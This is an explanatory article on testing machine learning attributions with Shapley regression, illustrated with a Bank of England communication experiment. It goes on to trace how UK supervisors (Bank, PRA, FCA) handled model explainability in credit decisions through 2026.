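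The test was fairly easy because the standard deviation of the noise was only 10% of that of the signal, whereas individual behaviour is usually much harder to predict. Whether a component counts as spurious also depends on the background. Joseph's method for treatment effects uses untreated cases (t = 0) as the background, so z₁ has no main effect. If the background had been the whole sample, half of it treated, z₁ would have had a true main effect of 0.5 × z₁, and its coefficient should have gone to 1.

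### A plainer summary of Bank policy

Joseph's real-world example comes from an experiment on how well the public understands the Bank. Bholat, Broughton and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing central bank communications with behavioural insights*, randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to read one of four summaries of the Bank's February 2018 Inflation Report. Joseph compares two of them. The standard summary was 879 words long and required a university student's reading level. The "relatable" summary was 407 words long, addressed readers as "you", referred to rising prices instead of inflation, and explained how 2% inflation changes the price of a £100 basket of shopping.

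The average comprehension score was 2.53 out of 7 with the standard summary and 3.80 with the relatable one. Joseph reports 538 people in the first group and 628 in the second, which do not add up to the total he gives, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

He estimated the effect of the relatable summary with seven models. Three were of the same types as in the simulation, and one was a causal forest, which is a random forest adapted to estimate treatment effects. The other three were X-learners, which model the treated and untreated groups separately and then combine the results. For each model, he split the predicted effect on each person into a part common to everyone and parts that vary with age, income, gender and other characteristics.

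All seven models estimated an average effect close to the 1.33 points that a linear regression gives. When Joseph regressed the scores of both groups on the predicted effects, the coefficients were between 0.84 and 1.02, and all were highly significant. But a model can do well on this test just by separating people who read the relatable summary from people who did not. To find out whether the models had also learned who benefits more, Joseph repeated the regression using only the people who had read that summary. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

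| Model | Average effect | Coefficient on the predicted effect, treated only | Coefficient on the age part, treated only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.28 | 0.33 (−0.33 to 0.94) | 0.92 (−0.55 to 2.25) |
| Support vector machine | 1.25 | 0.99 (−0.16 to 2.09) | 5.01 (3.57 to 6.68) |
| Neural network | 1.21 | 0.30 (−0.76 to 1.50) | 3.00 (−2.52 to 8.81) |
| Causal forest | 1.19 | 0.24 (−1.38 to 1.76) | 0.21 (−5.73 to 6.22) |
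| X-learner with random forests | 1.31 | 0.70 (0.08 to 1.29) | 1.65 (−0.11 to 3.13) |
| X-learner with support vector machines | 1.40 | 1.52 (0.93 to 2.11) | 2.79 (2.07 to 3.72) |
| X-learner with neural networks | 1.32 | 0.39 (−0.12 to 0.89) | 2.00 (−0.77 to 4.92) |

Joseph concludes that only three of the seven had learned a reliable spread of effects: the support vector machine and the X-learners built on support vector machines and random forests. The evidence for the support vector machine is weak. Its coefficient of 0.99 looks almost perfect next to the random forest's 0.33, but its interval runs from below zero to above 2 and covers most of the random forest's interval. It passes, with a p-value of 0.04, only because the test is one-sided.

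The age results show that a model can find a signal without measuring its size accurately. All the models learned that the relatable summary helps older people more, and in the support vector machine the benefit levels off between the ages of 60 and 70. That model's coefficient of 5.01 is far above zero, so there is a signal, but it is also far above 1, which means that the contributions of age would have to be about five times as large to match the scores. Joseph accepts the general shape of the curve but advises caution about the values for individuals. The random forest's coefficient of 0.92 is much closer to 1, but its interval includes zero, so an analyst can learn less from it.

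There may be another reason for the 5.01. The regression contains only an intercept and the age part of the treatment effect, so if older people would score higher whichever summary they read, the coefficient would pick up that difference as well. This is plausible, since Joseph cites a review by Blinder and colleagues (2024) in which age is mostly associated with better knowledge of monetary policy. A cleaner test would include the main effect of age in the regression and use both groups.

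A Shapley regression tests one fitted model, and here the results varied a good deal between models. An analyst who cares about the input rather than the model could instead use the method in Williamson and Feng's *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020). They define an input's importance for a prediction task in the whole population, and derive confidence intervals and tests for it. When they predicted deaths in hospital, different algorithms gave similar estimates of importance. Their measure cannot show whether a particular lender's model has learned an effect correctly, which Joseph's coefficient is meant to test.

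### What the test assumes

Joseph's theorems assume that the model can learn the relationship with enough data. Models cannot learn some relationships, for instance when the number of inputs grows as fast as the number of observations. In such cases, the attributions may not approach the true contributions, and the coefficients may not approach 0 or 1. Even when the model can learn the relationship, a coefficient near zero may mean either that the input is noise or that the model needs more data.

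The theorems also assume that no relevant variable is missing. If a lender's data leave out past arrears, for example, the model may attribute some of their effect to the interest rate. The same pattern exists in the loans kept out of training, so the coefficient can be close to 1 and the test will not detect the mistake. In the Bank's experiment, random assignment rules out this problem for the average effect of the summary, but not for the role of age, because older readers may differ from younger ones in other ways that affect how much the summary helps them.

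Correlated inputs are still a problem. The first version assumed that inputs were independent. The current version uses the interaction terms to account for dependence, but the model still has to make predictions for impossible combinations of inputs.

Finally, the current version assumes independent observations. The first version did not, and Joseph applied it to quarterly economic data with standard errors that allow for correlation between neighbouring quarters. These standard errors correct the width of the confidence intervals, but a random split can still put one quarter in the training data and the next in the test data. It can also separate two loans to the same borrower. The model has then in effect been trained on part of the test data, and its coefficients can look better than they should. An analyst can reduce the problem by keeping all of a borrower's loans, or a whole stretch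 of time, in the same part of the split.

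## What the Bank and UK supervisors did with the research

### Forecasting inside the Bank

In his 2019 post, Joseph had the Bank's own decision-making committees in mind as well as lenders. He argued that a committee that receives a machine learning forecast alongside the usual ones needs to understand where they differ.

His example was the UK unemployment network in which private debt growth accounts for about 8.4% of the output. The network predicts the change in unemployment one year ahead, and it fitted the data better than a linear regression with the same inputs. The two models' root mean squared errors, a measure of the typical size of a model's errors, differed by about 11% for the UK and 36% for the US.

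Marcus Buckmann and Joseph later set out a general procedure in another staff working paper, *An interpretable machine learning workflow with an application to economic forecasting* (2022). They demonstrated it by forecasting US unemployment a year ahead from a public database of monthly economic series:

1. Compare the machine learning models with simpler ones. If they do not forecast better, there is little reason to put up with their opacity.
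2. Split the predictions into Shapley values to see which inputs matter and what shape each relationship takes.
3. Run a Shapley regression to test which of those relationships are signal.

Gradient boosting and neural networks forecast better than the linear models, and the Shapley values showed non-linear relationships that made economic sense. A small set of inputs that experts had selected gave the best balance between accuracy and interpretability, so the procedure still depends on economists' judgement.

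It is harder to tell how far such forecasts influenced the Bank's decisions. In *DP5/22* (2022), a discussion paper on AI issued jointly with the FCA, the Bank of England reported using AI to study non-linear interactions between variables, which it said could help to forecast GDP growth, bank distress and financial crises. That description fits Joseph's work but does not mention Shapley values or any policy decision that relied on them.

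### "Sufficient interpretability"

In May 2019, before the mortgage study was published, the FCA article *Explaining why the computer says ‘no’* announced it as forthcoming joint work. Bracke (then at the FCA) and Jung (then at the Bank), two of the study's authors, wrote the article with Karen Croxson, the FCA's head of research, after a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

The three authors started from a lender's choice between a simpler model, which may be somewhat less accurate, and a complex one, which takes extra work to explain. They proposed aiming for "sufficient interpretability", the point at which the demand for explanation meets the supply.

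The demand for explanation depends partly on the decision. Someone refused a mortgage may want to know why and what to change, whereas a critically ill patient may prefer an accurate diagnosis to an explained one. It also depends on who is asking. The applicant needs a short summary of the main factors, while the senior manager responsible for the model needs to understand much more and make sure it has been properly tested. A regulator needs evidence that someone is effectively accountable. Jung and Bracke later developed the same idea in a list of five types of explanation.

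According to the article, the team working on the mortgage study used the explanations to build a second, simpler model that helped show why some mortgages counted as high-risk. The original model still made the predictions. The article warned that such methods may give only indicative insight, which might not be enough where people want a nearly complete explanation.

The idea of "sufficient interpretability" explains why one rule would not suit every model, but it gives lenders no standard for judging whether an explanation is good enough. The authors expected society to settle that standard through debate and experiment. A supervisor would have to decide what is sufficient for a mortgage before inspecting a bank against it.

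### From a discussion paper to model risk principles

In DP5/22, published in October 2022, the supervisors asked whether existing rules were enough for AI. They treated explainability mainly as a problem of risk and accountability. Some banks use their own models of default to work out how much capital they must hold. If the relationships in the data change and nobody can see how a complex model is responding, the bank could hold the wrong amount of capital. On consumer protection, they wrote that firms should be able to "monitor, explain, and justify" differences in price and value between groups of customers. They also noted that traditional models can be just as hard to explain.

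The discussion paper acknowledged that model risk rules contained no explicit guidance on explainability. Model risk management is a firm's procedures for checking, approving and monitoring the models it relies on, and the PRA was already consulting on new principles for it. It published them in May 2023 as supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, and they took effect a year later. They cover five areas:

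- identifying models and classifying their risk
- governance
- development, implementation and use
- independent validation
- measures to reduce model risk

The consultation had proposed applying the principles to all UK-incorporated banks and building societies. The final version, SS1/23, covers only those with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. These firms rate the complexity of each model, and for newer techniques they may consider how interpretable and explainable the model is. Models rated as more complex get closer scrutiny. A bank that uses an opaque model to predict defaults should therefore expect to do more to justify it, though SS1/23 does not ban such models.

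In the Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023), the supervisors summarised 54 responses to the discussion paper but did not propose any policy. Respondents thought the PRA's principles were enough to cover the model risks of AI, although some points needed strengthening or clarifying. Some wanted supervisors to make sure firms could explain models bought from outside suppliers, who did not always provide enough information.

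### Do explanations help customers spot mistakes?

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) tested whether customers can use the reasons they are given for a credit decision, in an online experiment with 8,860 UK adults. The researchers, from the FCA and the University of Warwick, built a simple decision tree from credit file data to predict missed payments. Each participant judged the same five credit decisions and earned money for correct answers. Two of the decisions were right, and three were wrongful rejections.

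The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four kinds of explanation. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, without showing how the algorithm used it. The second listed only the factors the algorithm had considered, with their importance and direction, much as a lender might summarise Shapley values. The third combined elements of the first two, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements with the first kind, and how far each of the others differed from it in percentage points.

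| Decision | All data | Factors | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct rejection | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejection due to wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Rejection that relied too much on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Rejection that ignored relevant factors | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |

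Explaining the algorithm's reasoning helped people slightly when the data were wrong, but made them worse at noticing when the reasoning was poor. In one case, the algorithm rejected an applicant with an income of £180,000 who was using only 11% of their available credit, because its decision depended only on debt collection accounts. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the reasoning checked whether the algorithm had followed it rather than whether it was sensible, but they had not designed the experiment to test that idea.

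People who saw only the data accepted the correct rejection about as often as everyone else, so they were not simply more suspicious. But the overall result depends on the mix of cases. Two of the five contained faulty reasoning, and the list of factors could have performed best if more cases had contained data errors and fewer had contained faulty reasoning. The experiment also had no group without an explanation, so it cannot show whether any of the four explanations is better than none.

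Participants who saw only the data were more accurate than the other groups but less confident. Of these participants, 72% felt able to challenge a wrong decision, compared with 76–78% in the other groups. A lender that asked customers whether they liked its explanations could therefore choose one that made them worse at spotting errors. Attributions like those in the mortgage study could have the same effect, because even an accurate account of a bad model may make its decision seem reasonable.

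### Supervision in 2026

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England's third joint survey with the FCA, found that 75% of firms were using AI, up from 58% in 2022. While 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, 46% said they understood it only partly. This partial understanding was largely due to the use of models from outside suppliers.

The fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), suggests that firms also depend on outside suppliers for important systems. Third-party AI reached 53% of high-materiality systems in that survey, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). The 2024 survey found that outside suppliers provided a third of all AI uses, including minor systems, so the two figures do not show a trend.

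A lender that buys a model from a supplier can apply QII to it if the lender can run the model many times and has suitable background data. It can also regress outcomes on the model's attributions for new loans that the supplier did not use in training. But it needs the supplier's cooperation to carry out Joseph's full Shapley regression procedure, which retrains the model repeatedly to measure uncertainty.

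In late 2025, the PRA held roundtables with banks and insurers on the obstacles to adopting AI. Participants broadly supported the existing approach and saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). Separate sessions with chief risk officers covered how to apply the model risk principles, including explainability, data quality and monitoring. The PRA planned to repeat the meetings in 2026.

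The regulatory news service RegAlert reports in its *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) that cautious risk departments and traditional model validation were slowing firms down, which had prompted calls for updated expectations on testing and outcomes. RegAlert also reports that explainability remains on the agenda of the AI Consortium, a group of public and private bodies that the Bank and the FCA set up in May 2025.

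In October 2026, the FCA published *AI in financial services*, which gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement. The FCA drew these from talks with industry, its supervisory work and the schemes in which firms test AI with its support, and updated them on 1 December. Lenders can learn from such examples what the FCA considers good work, which they could not learn from the 2019 article.

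### Which links to the research are documented

| Document | Connection with the Bank's staff research |
|---|---|
| FCA article, May 2019 | Shares two authors with the mortgage study and announces it |
| DP5/22, October 2022 | Cites the May 2019 article in a footnote |
| SS1/23, May 2023 | Came later |
| FS2/23, October 2023 | Came later |
| FCA experiment, February 2025 | Came later, with no shared author and no Bank staff research among its references |
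| PRA roundtables and follow-up, 2025–26 | Came later |
| Bank and FCA survey, 2026 | Came later |
| FCA good practice examples, October 2026 | Came later |

Only the first two rows support a claim of influence. The article shows that the mortgage work fed into an FCA publication, which is unsurprising because the same people wrote both. The footnote is better evidence because it shows that the people drafting a policy document thought the article worth consulting. But it only refers readers to the article for a discussion of the black box problem and possible approaches to explainability, and the discussion paper does not adopt the idea of sufficient interpretability.

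The list of reports on AI in finance in the Bank of England's *Appendices to Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2022) includes several other Bank publications but neither working paper. Both documented links lead to the mortgage study, not the Shapley regression.

The main structure of SS1/23 comes from SS3/18, the PRA's 2018 model risk principles for stress testing, which predate both papers and call for independent validation. SS1/23 mentions explainability and came out four years after the two papers, but this does not show that they influenced it.

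### A condition of use, or one control among several

Some people think a model should be used for important decisions only if it can be adequately explained. An applicant who does not know why a lender refused them cannot correct a false record or improve the next application. Croxson, Bracke and Jung note that US law already requires lenders to give specific reasons for adverse credit decisions. Another argument is accountability. UK regulators can take action against senior managers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area, and a manager would find it hard to defend a model that nobody at the firm could explain.

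Others see explanation as one control alongside testing, monitoring and clear responsibility. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work because trials have shown that the drugs work, as the 2019 article points out. People cannot fully explain their own decisions either. Explanations can also be wrong, as Bank staff found for correlated inputs in their June 2026 simulation. If supervisors required an explanation for every model, firms could meet the requirement with unreliable attributions. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reports a related view from executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, an international body. They suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a person in the decision process.

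The other controls have weaknesses too. Mortgage defaults can take years to appear, so monitoring may reveal a fault only after a lender has made thousands of loans. Tests on past data may reveal little about how a model would perform if interest rates rose sharply. The supervisors warned in DP5/22 that human reviewers may simply accept what a system recommends.

UK policy is closer to the second position. SS1/23 makes explainability one factor in a model's risk rating, and Belton and colleagues state that the FCA does not specifically require firms to explain how AI determines creditworthiness. The expectation that firms can explain and justify price differences is nearer to the first position, but it concerns outcomes for groups of customers and does not require firms to explain every prediction.

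### Illustration: reviewing a mortgage default model

The following list is an illustration, not a regulatory checklist. A reviewer could ask a lender to show:

1. **The benefit of complexity.** How much better does the model predict defaults than a logistic regression, on loans made after the training period?
2. **Stable reasons.** For 200 declined applicants, how often does the main reason change when the lender redraws the background loans? If it changes for 60 of them, the lender should not present it to those applicants as the reason.
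3. **Correlated inputs.** Do the explanations still hold when the lender groups inputs such as loan amount and monthly repayment?
4. **Signal.** In a Shapley regression on loans kept out of training, what are each main input's coefficient, confidence interval and share of the output?
5. **Unfamiliar conditions.** What happens to predicted defaults if mortgage rates rise to 10% and the lender recalculates every repayment to match?
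6. **Useful letters.** When the lender plants errors in sample decisions, do customers who read its explanations find them?
7. **Responsibility.** Which senior manager can withdraw the model, and what monitoring result would lead them to do so?
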